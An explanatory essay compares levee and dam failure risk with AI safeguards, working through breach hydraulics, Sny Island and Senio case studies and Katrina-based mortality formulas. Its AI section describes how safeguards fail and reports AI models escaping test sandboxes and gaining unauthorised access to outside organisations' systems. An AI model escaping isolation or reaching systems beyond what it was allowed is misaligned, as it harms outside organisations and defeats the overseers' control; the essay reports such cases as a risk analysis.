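# Protection that makes failure worse: breached levees, failed dams and AI safeguards

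## What a protection holds back, and the risk that remains

A levee is an embankment or wall that keeps river floodwater off the land behind it. Levees make floods rarer, but they occasionally fail, and the land can then flood with deeper, faster water than if there had been no levee. Flood engineers have ways to compare the two cases and plan for the worse one. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on their own protections, called safeguards, to keep capable models from doing harm. Whether a failed safeguard can also cause more harm than having none is a newer and less settled question.

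Two hypothetical valleys have the same shape, the same river and the same number of people living on low ground, but only one has a levee. When the same flood comes down both, the people behind the levee stay dry as long as the water stays below its top, while homes in the other valley flood. Then the river rises past what the levee can hold. Which valley is worse off now?

If the levee stays standing, only the top of the flood spills over it, and the people behind it probably still do better than their neighbours. If the levee breaches, they may do much worse. The valleys have equal populations so that any difference between them comes from the water. Towns often grow behind levees, and a flood can then kill more people simply because more people live in its path.

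### What levees and dams do

Most levees are made of compacted earth. Infrastructure Report Card's *Levees* (2025), an assessment by American civil engineers, puts the earthen share in the United States at more than 97%, with concrete, rock and steel floodwalls making up the rest. The national database lists about 24,000 miles of levee, and 23 million Americans live or work behind one. A levee system also includes gates, drains and pumping stations to remove rain that falls on the protected side.

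No levee keeps out every flood. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which built or oversees many American levees, defines a levee's job in *Incorporating Life Safety in to Planning Studies* (2019) as excluding water "for a limited range of flood events". That range is commonly measured against the flood with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Levees that meet this standard, along with rules on design and upkeep, can earn accreditation under the federal flood insurance programme. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one such flood is about 26%. The American Geosciences Institute's *What Levees Do and Do Not Do* lists local rainfall, backed-up drains and groundwater among the sources of water that a levee does not stop.

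A dam stands across a river and stores water behind it. Its operators release water through outlet works and, in a flood, through a spillway, a channel that carries the excess safely past the dam. Unlike a levee, which holds back floodwater from the river, a dam creates the reservoir it holds back, so its failure can release far more water than the river is carrying at the time.

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) for hydropower dams include the principle that nobody may operate a dam in a way that makes the flood downstream more severe than it would have been if the dam had never existed. This rule covers only how people operate a dam, so it cannot limit the flood from a dam that has broken.

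### Four routes for the water

Federal engineers sort floods behind levees and below dams into four "inundation scenarios". The Bureau of Reclamation, a large federal dam owner, lists them in *Governance and Guidelines* (2019), a chapter of the dam and levee manual it shares with the Corps.

In a *breach before overtopping*, the structure gives way while the water is still below its top. Seepage is often the suspected cause. Water works through or under the bank and weakens it, leaving little for an inspector to see. An earthquake may also break a dam while the river is low.

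In *overtopping with breach*, water rises over the top of the levee, runs down the far side and cuts away the soil until a gap opens. Of roughly 500 levee systems in the Corps's portfolio that have overtopped, about 100 breached as a result.

In a *malfunction or operator error*, the bank is sound, but a gate sticks, a pump stops or somebody opens the wrong valve. For levees, the Bureau of Reclamation also includes in this category cases where rain on the protected side overwhelms the drains.

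Water can get past a levee or dam without a breach. A flood may overtop a levee that stays standing, or a dam's spillway may release more water than the channel below can carry. In these cases nobody has made a mistake. The flood was too big for the protection, or the protection was never meant to be very large.

### Incremental, non-breach and residual risk

The manual derives three measures of risk from the four routes. Incremental risk covers the routes that involve a failure, which are the two kinds of breach and malfunction or operator error. It counts only harm "over and above" what the same flood would have done if the structure had held. Non-breach risk is the risk that remains when everything works as intended. Residual risk combines the two and is all the risk people still face once the protection is in place.

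To see how the figures fit together, suppose a levee protects a small town in a valley. Over 1,000 years, the town faces 20 moderate floods, which stay below the top of the levee, and 5 large ones, which rise above it. The table shows what happens in these 25 floods.

| What happens | Times in 1,000 years | Deaths each time | Deaths had the levee worked | Deaths with no levee at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
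| Moderate flood, levee holds | 17 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Moderate flood, levee breaches | 1 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Moderate flood, gate left open | 2 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Large flood, overtopping with breach | 2 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Large flood, overtopping without breach | 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Incremental risk is the third column minus the fourth, multiplied by the number of times. The early breach contributes 20 deaths, the open gate 10, and the two overtopping breaches 40 each, which makes 110 deaths in 1,000 years. Each of the five large floods causes 10 deaths even if the levee stands, so non-breach risk is 50 deaths. Residual risk is the sum of the two, or 160 deaths in 1,000 years. Multiplying the second column by the third gives the same total, but only because non-breach risk also counts the 10 unavoidable deaths from each large flood that ends in a breach.

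The last column compares the levee with an open valley, which answers the question about the two valleys. None of the three official measures makes this comparison. Incremental risk compares a broken levee with an unbroken one. This levee is worth having, because the same floods would kill 220 people in 1,000 years without it and 160 with it. But when it breaches in a large flood, 50 people die, compared with 20 in the open valley. A gate left open does slightly less harm than having no levee. A protection can therefore lower the total number of deaths and still make some of its own failures worse than no protection, and an average over all years will hide this. How far real breaches behave like this invented one has to be measured.

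The terms also cause confusion in practice. The Corps uses "levee risk" as another name for incremental risk, and FERC notes that people often mean incremental risk when they say just "risk". A low levee risk therefore doesn't mean that water will rarely come over the top of a sound levee. The Corps has committed to assessing and communicating non-breach risk for its dams and levees. At the Bureau of Reclamation, the Dam Safety Office concentrates on incremental risk and leaves the rest to another part of the organisation.

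### Why a failure rate is half a statement

Analysts in this field calculate risk by multiplying the chance of a load (a flood, an earthquake) by the chance that the structure fails under that load, and then by the harm that follows if it does. *Flood Risk General Information*, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) wrote for the public, describes flood risk more simply as a combination of how well a levee can keep water out and what would happen if the water got in.

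Two levees that fail equally often can carry very different risks, because one may kill more people each time it fails. FERC's standard method for finding the average number of deaths per failure is to divide the average yearly loss of life by the yearly probability of failure. The levee in the table fails five times in 1,000 years, counting the open gate, and its incremental risk over that period is 110 deaths, or 22 per failure. If engineers raised the levee so that it failed half as often, but the higher water behind it made each failure three times as deadly, the incremental risk would rise to 165 deaths, even though the town could truthfully say that the levee was twice as reliable.

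American levees can also be accredited and still be rated high risk. Accreditation certifies that a levee meets minimum requirements and can be expected to reduce the risk from the 1% flood. The Army Corps of Engineers' risk ratings relate a levee's condition to the possible consequences for the people behind it. According to the Infrastructure Report Card, about 27% of the accredited levees in the Corps's portfolio are rated moderate, high or very high risk, and 45 levees rated high or very high risk have full or provisional accreditation.

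For this reason, agencies' risk guidelines get stricter as the potential harm grows. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both use a limit of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which the Corps applies to the risk to the most exposed person and the bureau applies to the chance that the dam fails. Both expect a lower probability for disasters that would kill many people at once. When a levee breach would kill 1,000 people or more and analysts put its chance at one in a million a year or less, the Corps requires close scrutiny before anyone calls the risk tolerable, because methods for estimating such small probabilities are weak. The judgment then has to rest more on the estimated consequences.

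### AI safeguards and risk reports

A large AI model learns from vast amounts of text and code, and some of what it learns could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. A model that can run programs and use the internet by itself could also do damage that nobody asked for. A safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from causing harm it is able to cause. A model's unsafeguarded capability is what it can do when its safeguards are absent or have failed. Safeguards hold back this capability roughly as a levee holds back a river.

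There are four common kinds of AI safeguard. In refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests. Filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material as it appears. Monitors look through records of what a model has done, often after the event, and pass suspicious cases to staff. Isolation means running a model in a closed environment, or sandbox, that should prevent it from reaching the internet or other people's systems. Developers usually combine several of these. Monitoring and investigation do catch real misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, detected and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse.

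Developers describe these measures, and the dangers they address, in risk reports. Anthropic writes its reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The first was its *Risk Report* (2026) of February, and the company expects to publish a new one every three to six months. Each report covers a handful of threats, such as a novice using a model to make a known biological weapon. It describes how each threat could lead to harm, how large and how likely the harm might be, what the models can do and what could prevent the harm. It then rates the overall risk in words. In February the rating for known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Outside checks are still limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one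 section of the August edition for the evaluation group METR. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

Each of the four routes for floodwater has a counterpart in AI safeguards. A breach before overtopping corresponds to a safeguard that fails under an attack it was meant to stop, as when a filter trained to block questions about pathogens lets through a plainly worded one. Overtopping with breach corresponds to an attack or model behaviour beyond what the designers planned for, which defeats the safeguard and leaves the way open to whatever follows. Malfunction or operator error corresponds to a sound safeguard that somebody has switched off or set up wrongly. Water passing without a breach corresponds to harm that gets through while every safeguard works as intended, for instance through a vetted customer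 whom the developer has exempted from the filters.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that case and reports three in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic also allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, because the company's legitimate work needs answers that the filters would block. Like a spillway, these exemptions let something through on purpose and under control, and the developer accepts the risk.

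The clearest case of operator error came to light in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on the second edition of the risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled the biological filters on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. It also turned off the logging, so nobody noticed. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, which suggests that the eleven-month lapse did not lead to serious harm. The company nonetheless raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. The incident showed that the filters had been absent more often than the first report assumed, but it showed very little about the harm that could have followed.

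Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calculates risk by multiplying factors, much as dam engineers do. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the three factors that the company uses for misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm left unmitigated. The last factor corresponds to the levee's chance of failure, but it runs from zero, when the safeguards stop everything, to one, when they stop nothing and the harm is the same as it would be without them. The three factors therefore cannot represent a protection that adds harm, such as the levee in the table, which led to 50 deaths in a flood that would have killed 20 people without it.

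## Comparing a breached levee with no levee in the same flood

The 50 deaths behind the broken levee and the 20 in the open valley were hypothetical. To find out what a real breach adds, engineers run the same flood through a computer model twice, once with the levee and once without it as the baseline. They compare how deep the water gets at each house, how fast it moves and when it arrives. A levee changes the flood even before it breaks, by raising the river.

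### The river rises between its levees

A river in flood normally spreads over its floodplain, the low ground beside it. The water there is shallow and slow, and some of it stays for days before draining back, which lowers the flood's peak downstream. Levees cut the river off from the floodplain, so the same flow has to pass through a narrower space and runs deeper. Hydrologists call the added height a surcharge.

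The Sny Island levees protect 459 square kilometres beside the Upper Mississippi. In *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA*, Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues (2016) calculated that these levees raise floodwater by 1.2 to 1.5 m on average and by as much as 2.4 m in places.

People outside the levees get this extra water even when no levee fails. *Behind the Levee*, UC Davis' account of the same research, gives a figure of up to 8 feet (2.4 m) for Hannibal, Missouri. According to PreventionWeb, residents on the Missouri side had complained for some time that the Sny district had raised its levees above the authorised height, and that its farmland then stayed dry while Missouri farms behind lower levees flooded. The Army Corps of Engineers has since built a $500,000 computer model of the Upper Mississippi that simulates, among other things, the effect of larger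 levees.

*New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) simulated the world's rivers with and without levees. In the simulations, levees considerably reduced flood hazard overall but increased it along stretches of river that had none.

A breach can remove part of the surcharge. In May 2023 the Senio, a small river in northern Italy, rose almost to the top of its levees, spilled over and broke through them in ten places along 23 km. Aureli, Carta and colleagues (2026), in *Flood dynamics driven by multiple levee breaches*, reconstructed the flood on a grid of one-metre squares. The river dropped quickly as the gaps opened. At one gauge it carried more water at a given height than it had two weeks earlier, in a flood that the levees mostly contained. An analyst who assumes the river stays at its pre-breach height will therefore overestimate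 the flood behind the levee, at least on a small river.

### Water through the gap

Just before a breach, the river may stand several metres above the land behind the levee, and the breach releases this built-up water all at once. Without a levee, this height difference hardly develops, because water on the land rises along with the river.

Engineers often treat the gap as a broad-crested weir, a wide, flat sill with water pouring over it. The formula in San Diego State University's *Discharge over a broad-crested weir*, an online calculator, multiplies a constant by the width of the sill and by the head raised to the power of 1.5. The head, h, is the height of the river's surface above the bottom of the gap. In metric units the constant is about 1.7, so the flow through each metre of the gap's width is:

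q = 1.7 h^1.5

The constant comes from the depth and speed of water crossing a sill. The depth falls to two-thirds of the head, and the speed equals the square root of the product of that depth and gravity (9.8 m/s²). With a head of 3 m, the water in the gap is 2 m deep and moves at about 4.4 m/s. Depth times speed gives 8.8 m²/s, which matches the formula, so a gap 100 m wide passes about 880 cubic metres per second.

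Because flow depends on head to the power of 1.5, a change in head causes a proportionally larger change in flow. Suppose the levee's surcharge accounts for 1.2 m of the 3 m head. Without it the head would be 1.8 m and the flow about 4.1 m²/s, so the surcharge more than doubles the flow through the gap.

The speeds that Aureli and colleagues simulated on the Senio are close to the formula's. Water moved at up to 4 m/s near the breaches and along some streets in the town of Castel Bolognese, but generally below 1 m/s over farmland. The extra force of a breach is therefore concentrated near the gap and wherever streets or underpasses channel the water. The National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) describes how a breach might leave most homes with water 2 feet above the ground floor, while the depth, speed and scouring close to the gap could destroy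 a home completely.

Most breaches start less than 100 m wide and grow. Water running over or through the bank carries soil away, which enlarges the opening, lets in more water and speeds up the erosion. At La Steccaia, one of the largest Senio breaches, the simulated water began to flow over the levee at about six in the evening, and the gap reached its full depth five and a half hours later.

A breach in July 2024 at Tuanzhou, a township on embanked land beside Dongting Lake in central China, started much smaller. A resident told Sixth Tone that a farmer grazing cattle noticed a hole about the size of a bowl. The gap was about 10 m wide on the first day, almost 150 m the next morning and 220 m by that afternoon. *Analysis on embankment failure process and flood routing simulation of Tuanzhou embankment* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) uses measurements of the gap's width and flow to divide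 its growth into three stages, in which the water first cut downwards, then widened the gap, and finally poured through at a steady rate.

### How an enclosed basin fills

Levees often join high ground or other levees, so the land behind them forms a basin. Suppose the 100 m gap opens into a flat basin of 2 square kilometres. At 880 cubic metres a second, about 3.2 million cubic metres of water would enter in an hour, enough to cover the basin to a depth of 1.6 m, which is above most adults' shoulders.

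Each row of the next table changes one or two conditions. In the last row, the levee stays standing while 20 cm of water flows over a 500 m stretch of it.

| Case | Width of flow | Head | Area behind levee | Flow | Rise in first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 100 m | 3 m | 2 km² | 880 m³/s | 1.6 m |
| No surcharge | 100 m | 1.8 m | 2 km² | 410 m³/s | 0.7 m |
| Gap just opening | 10 m | 3 m | 2 km² | 88 m³/s | 0.16 m |
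| Much larger basin | 100 m | 3 m | 48 km² | 880 m³/s | 0.07 m |
| Overtopping without breach | 500 m | 0.2 m | 2 km² | 76 m³/s | 0.14 m |

Most of the example's simplifications make the flood look worse. It assumes that the gap is fully open from the start, with its bottom level with the ground. It also keeps the river at a constant height, which only a large river could do. The whole Senio flood came to about 51 million cubic metres, which a flow of 880 cubic metres a second would use up in 16 hours. Finally, the example assumes that the basin is flat and the water covers it evenly. In reality, low ground fills first, so some homes get much more than 1.6 m of water in the first hour and others stay dry.

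The formula also ignores the water collecting behind the levee, which eventually pushes back against the incoming flow. According to *Broad‐Crested Weir*, a study of such sills, this effect begins only when the water on the far side reaches about 75% of the head. In the main example that is 2.25 m, which the basin reaches after about 85 minutes, so the figure for the first hour is unaffected. After that, the flow slows until the basin is level with the river.

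Better models need good data on how fast a breach grows, which engineers rarely have. *Applying Mechanistic Dam Breach Models to Historic Levee Breaches* (2016), by Army Corps engineers, ranks the size and timing of breach flow among the most difficult and uncertain parts of levee risk analysis. Many estimates rely on a few past breaches or on equations derived from dam failures. Aureli and colleagues had no soil tests for the Senio levees, so they tried three sets of erosion values and kept the one that best matched the recorded water levels.

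Without the levee and its 1.2 m surcharge, the river in this example would peak 1.8 m above the land instead of 3 m. If the river rose 15 cm an hour, the water would take 12 hours to reach that depth. Behind the breached levee, the water reaches 1.8 m in about 70 minutes, about ten times faster, and can keep rising to 3 m.

Tuanzhou shows how completely a real basin can fill. Liu and colleagues estimated that 253 million cubic metres of water entered. Sixth Tone reported that the flood covered nearly 48 square kilometres, which would make the average depth a little over 5 m. By the end of the simulation, the water was more than 1.5 m deep over 92.7% of the area and reached 8.2 m at the deepest point. Its average speed was 0.37 m/s after four hours and 0.43 m/s after ten, but only 0.05 m/s after twenty.

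The land beside the Senio was more open, and the flooding was shallower. In most of Castel Bolognese the water was 20 to 40 cm deep, though it reached 1.4 m or more in underpasses and low spots. Road and railway embankments held the water back in places, making it deeper on the upstream side. Even the shallower water did extensive damage, because many buildings there have basements.

### Less time to leave, and a slow return to dry land

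People on an open floodplain can watch the river rise, but people behind a levee may see dry ground until it breaches, and the water can then reach them sooner than a slow rise would. *Simulation of the flood evolution process and emergency evacuation process* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger at Tuanzhou by combining a model of the flood with the quickest road routes out of each village. The journeys were 4 to 11 km long and all took more than an hour, with the slowest taking 80 minutes. Villages in the north had long routes, while heavy traffic on a township road slowed people leaving the central and southern villages. Water cut routes from the northern and central villages within two hours of the breach and began to cover the southern routes after about three. Everybody could leave in time if officials gave an hour's warning before the breach, but with half an hour or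 less, people in the northern villages, nearest the gap, could not.

In the actual event, officials evacuated all 7,680 residents, and Sixth Tone reported no injuries. The embankment had also broken in 1996, so some residents already knew the danger.

Floodwater also takes longer to reach places further from the gap. On the Senio, witnesses recalled the flood reaching the hamlet of Biancanigo about three hours after water began to flow over the levee at La Steccaia, and the centre of Castel Bolognese after about five hours. It reached Solarolo, further away, the next morning. These times agree well with the simulation, although nobody watched the breach grow.

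When the Desimone levee broke beside the Green River near Seattle in December 2025, officials had to act before they knew how far the water would spread. The City of Tukwila's *Desimone Levee Breach Information* (2025) told people in parts of three cities to "GO NOW". Newsday reported that the first flash flood warning covered nearly 47,000 people, and that forecasters cut this to 7,000 within a few hours. The water stayed in small industrial areas and nobody was hurt. A short warning time leads to unnecessary evacuations as well as late ones. How much it adds to deaths also depends on the water's depth and speed and on how people respond.

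A breached levee can trap floodwater on the land behind it. On an open floodplain, much of the water drains back as the river falls, but behind a levee it may have to be pumped out or released through a second gap. After workers sealed the Tuanzhou breach, they expected pumping out the water to take 17 days, according to China Daily's *Drainage work begins after dike breach sealed* (2024).

Some of the Senio's floodwater drained back into the river by itself, through more breaches. Water that had escaped at La Steccaia crossed the fields and flowed over the levee from the land side at Biancanigo. The river carried about 12 million cubic metres more downstream of that breach than upstream. The returning water moved slowly because the river was nearly as high as the flooded land, and it took about 22 hours to wear the levee down.

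### The Sny Island study

Pinter and colleagues compared flood depths, and also asked whether each building would suffer more damage over the years with the levees or without them. *Integrated Hydraulic and Economic Modeling of Flood Inundation and Levee Impacts* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2014), an earlier summary of their work, describes the method. They modelled 134 km of the Mississippi, using a simple model for the channel and a more detailed one for water flowing over land. They simulated a 2-year flood, which has a 50% chance of happening in any year, a 5-year flood, a 100-year flood and a much rarer one. The rarest was a 500-year flood according to the 2014 summary, but a 400-year flood according to UC Davis.

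The team simulated each flood with the present levees, without the Sny levees, and with breaches. They based the breach scenarios on estimates of how likely the levees were to fail at different water levels. They then used a federal damage model to calculate losses for each building in the floodplain, as well as for utilities and crops. A building's yearly benefit from the levee is its damage without the levee minus its damage with it, averaged over floods of every size, weighted by how often they occur. Comparing damage to the same buildings with and without the levees separates the levees' effect on the water from any later growth in settlement.

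The levees prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farming and to a small number of low-lying properties. But up to 31% of homes, 22% of commercial buildings and 8% of farm buildings had higher average yearly losses with the levees than they would have had without them. These buildings' extra losses came to $562,500 a year, about 1% of the damage the levees prevented.

Most of the homes that were worse off with the levees stood on higher ground at the inland edge of the floodplain. Before the levees, floods rarely reached them, so the levees had little damage to prevent. The levees raised the river, and when they broke or overtopped, this higher water could reach homes that the natural flood would have left dry. Low-lying homes were better off because they would otherwise have flooded often.

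Suppose a levee fails in one year out of 200 on average, and water then reaches two homes.

| | Low-lying home | Home at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Without levee: how often it floods | once in 5 years | once in 500 years |
| Damage each time | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Average yearly damage | $6,000 | $100 |
| With levee: how often it floods | once in 200 years | once in 200 years |
| Damage each time | $150,000 | $50,000 |
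| Average yearly damage | $750 | $250 |
| Yearly benefit of levee | $5,250 | −$150 |

The low-lying home benefits from the levee on average, even though each breach costs its owner five times as much as an ordinary flood would have. The yearly average doesn't show how severe a single breach is, as with the deaths in the invented town, so a breach could still be severe for some of the 69% or more of Sny homes that benefited.

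The study is limited as evidence about breaches because its results come from a model and depend on how often the levees would fail, which is hard to estimate. It also measures losses in dollars and leaves out deaths. The 31% is an upper figure for one levee system along a river where the surcharge is large, so it would be wrong to apply it to levees in general. Pinter nevertheless told UC Davis that the same risks and benefits occur in many levee systems around the world, and he recommends working them out building by building. He thinks a levee makes sense where it protects people and property that are already there, close together and of high value.

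Larger simulations give less information about individual homes. Aslam, Hirabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Flood volume allocation method for flood hazard mapping using river model*, simulated Japan's rivers with and without levees. In areas with levees, the levees cut the volume of floodwater by 10 to 15% for most sizes of flood, but they had less effect in the most extreme floods, when water flowed over them. In this method, water reaches the protected land only after filling the space between the levees, so it can't show what happens when a levee breaks before the water reaches its top.

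### When a breach is no worse than open flooding

In a flat, closed basin, a rough calculation shows whether a breach makes the water deeper. Let d be the depth the open river would have reached on the land, and s the surcharge. If the gap stays open long enough, the water behind the levee rises level with the river, to a depth of d + s. If the flood passes or workers close the gap first, the depth is only V/A, where V is the volume of water that got in and A is the area of the basin. The breach therefore produces a deeper flood than the open river only if there is a surcharge and V/A is greater than d.

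In the main example d is 1.8 m, so a 2 square kilometre basin needs 3.6 million cubic metres of water to reach that depth. That much flows through the gap in about 70 minutes, before anyone could plausibly repair it. A basin of 48 square kilometres would need 86 million cubic metres, which would take about 27 hours at the same flow. Fast repairs could keep the flood in this larger basin shallower than it would have been without a levee.

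Repairs often take longer than that. Xinhua's *Repair work underway following levee breach in C China's Henan* (2026) reported that a levee on the Beiru River in central China gave way in August 2026 after extreme rain and large releases from upstream reservoirs. The gap was more than 40 m wide. Workers took nearly two days to close it because the road along the levee was too narrow for heavy vehicles and they had to pass sandbags from hand to hand, according to Global Times' *Levee breach sealed in China's flood-hit Henan* (2026). Officials had moved more than 2,000 people, and neither outlet reported any casualties.

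A breach may also add little depth where the levee barely raises the water outside. One township's embankment probably has little effect on the level of a lake as big as Dongting. Without its embankment, Tuanzhou would probably have flooded to about the same depth in July 2024, but more slowly and with more warning. It would also have flooded in many other years.

Land behind a levee can also be so confined that a breach floods only the area that would flood without the levee. Aureli and colleagues found this on the right bank of the Senio, where the flooded areas would have been natural floodplain without levees. On the left bank, the water spread across the lowland and contributed to flooding in Castel Bolognese and Solarolo. A breach on one side of the river could therefore do about as much harm as having no levee, while a breach in the same levee system on the other side could do much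 more in the same flood.

A breach does less damage when the water on the land side is already nearly as high as the river. The returning flow at Biancanigo put only about a tenth as much erosive stress on the levee as the outflow at La Steccaia. This is one reason engineers sometimes choose a low point where a levee will overtop first, so that water enters gradually before a breach can occur. If the levee survives overtopping, as in the last row of the first table, the land may get only a small fraction of the water that a breach would let in.

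Even if a breached levee is no worse on average than no levee, it can be worse for the houses closest to the gap. A breach can put no more water on the land than an open flood would have, but still send it through the nearest street at 4 m/s.

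## Estimating deaths once a levee or dam has failed

A flood model can predict that a street will be under 3 m of water an hour after a breach. To estimate how many people will die there, analysts also need to know how many live on the street, how many will leave in time and how dangerous 3 m of water is to those who stay.

They usually work in four steps. They count the people in the area that would flood, mostly from census data, and call them the population at risk. They estimate how many of these people will get a warning and leave. They take the depth and speed of the water from the flood model. Then they apply a fatality rate, or mortality, which is the share of the people caught in the flood who die. Miller, Jonkman and Van Ledden (2015), in *Risk to life due to flooding in post-Katrina New Orleans*, put the calculation into one line:

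deaths = mortality × (1 − share evacuated) × population at risk

If 10,000 people live behind a levee, 80% leave and 1% of the rest die, the estimate is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 20 deaths. The mortality rate is the hardest of these numbers to find because it has to come from past floods, and only a few have good records of both the dead and the survivors.

### Mortality in New Orleans

On 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina pushed a storm surge against New Orleans, and the levees and floodwalls failed in more than 50 places. In *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment*, Jonkman (2007) used the disaster to work out how deaths depend on the floodwater. He had records of where searchers found 771 of the dead. Of these, 147 were outside the flooded area and 106 were in hospitals and shelters inside it, where people mostly died for lack of medical care. He attributed the other 518 deaths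 to the floodwater itself.

Counting the people exposed was harder. Nobody had recorded who stayed, so Jonkman assumed that 80% of residents had left the city and another 10% had gone to shelters such as the Superdome, a sports stadium. About 44,000 people remained exposed, and 1.2% of them died. He also had to assume that people left every neighbourhood at the same rate.

Jonkman then simulated the flood and compared mortality in each part of the city with the depth, speed and rise of the water. The results led him to treat the land near a large breach separately. Where the depth-velocity product, the depth of the water times its speed, exceeded 5 m²/s, 5.3% of the people exposed died. This figure comes from a single neighbourhood, the Lower Ninth Ward, where water from two large gaps knocked down houses. Everywhere else he related mortality to depth alone:

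mortality = Φ((ln h − 5.20) / 2.00)

Here h is the greatest water depth in metres, ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. For 3 m of water, ln h is 1.10 and (1.10 − 5.20) / 2.00 = −2.05. Φ(−2.05) is about 0.020, so about 2% of the people exposed die.

Φ produces an S-shaped curve. Boyd (2011), in *Fatalities Due to Hurricane Katrina's Impacts in Louisiana*, explains that this shape makes sense because water up to the chest drowns few people, the danger rises steeply around head height, and extra depth beyond that matters little to somebody who is already swimming or on a roof. But Jonkman's formula uses only the bottom of the S. Taken literally, it implies that half the people would die at a depth of 181 m, so it summarises only floods a few metres deep.

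Even as a summary of the data, the formula is loose, accounting for about 42% of the variation in mortality between places (R² = 0.42). Jonkman also left out New Orleans East, where the water was deep but mortality was lower, and including it would have weakened the fit considerably. His records covered only 69% of Louisiana's deaths, and his count of the people exposed could have been wrong by a factor of two. He calculated that the true mortality in any one place might be from half to 2.9 times his figure. The two rules together give 395 deaths for the areas he used, compared with 404 recorded, but he fitted the rules to those same deaths, so the match doesn't test them.

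The final version, *Loss of life caused by the flooding of New Orleans* (Jonkman, Maaskant and colleagues, 2009), analyses the same 771 deaths and still describes its results as preliminary. The rules apparently did not change, because Miller and colleagues cite the 2009 paper for them and give the same numbers. People copying the formula should check their source, because *Approaches for Estimating Flood Fatalities Relevant to Floodplain Management* (Smith and Rahman, 2016) swaps the labels on the 5.20 and the 2.00. With that error, the formula predicts that 43% of people die in 3 m of water.

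Boyd, who also worked on the 2009 paper, later assembled fuller data and estimated 600 to 700 flood deaths among about 63,000 people exposed, or 9 to 11 deaths per 1,000. He fitted the same kind of curve to measured depths, this time including New Orleans East, and got parameters of 4.46 and 1.66 instead of 5.20 and 2.00. His curve predicts fewer deaths in shallow water and slightly more in deep water.

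### How fast the water rises

In earlier floods, people were much more likely to die where the water rose quickly. Before Katrina, Jonkman derived rules, listed by Smith and Rahman, from disasters such as the 1953 North Sea flood in the Netherlands and Britain and a 1959 typhoon in Japan. Where the water rose at least 0.5 m an hour and became more than about 2 m deep, the formula's two parameters were 1.48 and 0.28. Where it rose more slowly, they were 7.60 and 2.75. For water 3 m deep, these rules give a mortality of 8.7% if it rises fast and 0.9% if it rises slowly.

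Jonkman found no such difference in New Orleans. When he applied the older rules to the city, they predicted 1,002 deaths, almost twice the 518 in his records. Most of the error was in one district, St. Bernard, where the water rose fast. The rules predicted 651 deaths there, but his records showed 190.

He offers several possible reasons. People were already alert because of the hurricane. Many of the dead were old or disabled and might not have reached an upper floor even in slowly rising water. Few houses away from the breaches collapsed, whereas many did in the earlier disasters. Errors in the data could also have hidden a real effect.

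Boyd's analysis leaves open whether a faster rise in water itself increases mortality. In his data, mortality was higher where the water rose faster, but those were nearly the same places where the depth-velocity product was high (the correlation between the two was 0.90). Once his model included depth and the depth-velocity product, adding the rate of rise did not improve it. Data from one city can hardly separate two factors that occurred together, so this result does not show that the speed of the rise is harmless. The question matters because water rises much faster after a breach.

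### The break-even rule

Suppose a river with no levee floods a town to a depth of 0.8 m, exposing 10,000 people. The New Orleans formula gives a mortality of 0.33%, or about 33 deaths. If the town instead has a levee that breaches and the water reaches 3 m, the formula gives about 201 deaths among the same number of people, six times as many.

Like the levee in the earlier invented town, this one may still save lives overall. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a flood without the levee and D₀ the deaths it causes, and let p₁ and D₁ be the same quantities for a levee failure. The average number of deaths a year is p₀D₀ without the levee and p₁D₁ with it. The levee lowers the average if

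p₁D₁ < p₀D₀

Dividing both sides by p₁D₀ gives

D₁ / D₀ < p₀ / p₁

The left side is how many times deadlier a flood becomes, and the right side is how many times rarer it becomes. A protection therefore lowers expected deaths only if it makes floods rarer by a larger factor than it makes them deadlier.

If the open river floods the town one year in 20, floods kill an average of 1.7 people a year. A levee that fails one year in 200 lowers that average to 1.0. A levee that fails one year in 100 raises it to 2.0, even though the town floods only one-fifth as often as it would without the levee. To avoid increasing average deaths, the levee must fail no more than about once in 120 years.

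Applying the formula to open flooding is an extrapolation, because Jonkman derived it from levee breaches in a city that most people had already left, and nearly 60% of the dead were over 65. In a slow, shallow flood on open land, the true mortality may be well below 0.33%. That would make D₀ smaller, so the levee would have to be more reliable to break even.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In every row, the river floods the town one year in 20 and the depths are 0.8 m and 3 m.

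| Assumption | Deaths in open flood | Deaths in breach | Times deadlier | Levee must fail less than once in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans formula | 33 | 201 | 6 | 120 years |
| Same, but 1,000 of the people live in the zone of fast water by the gap | 33 | 234 | 7 | 140 years |
| Boyd's version of the formula | 23 | 212 | 9 | 180 years |
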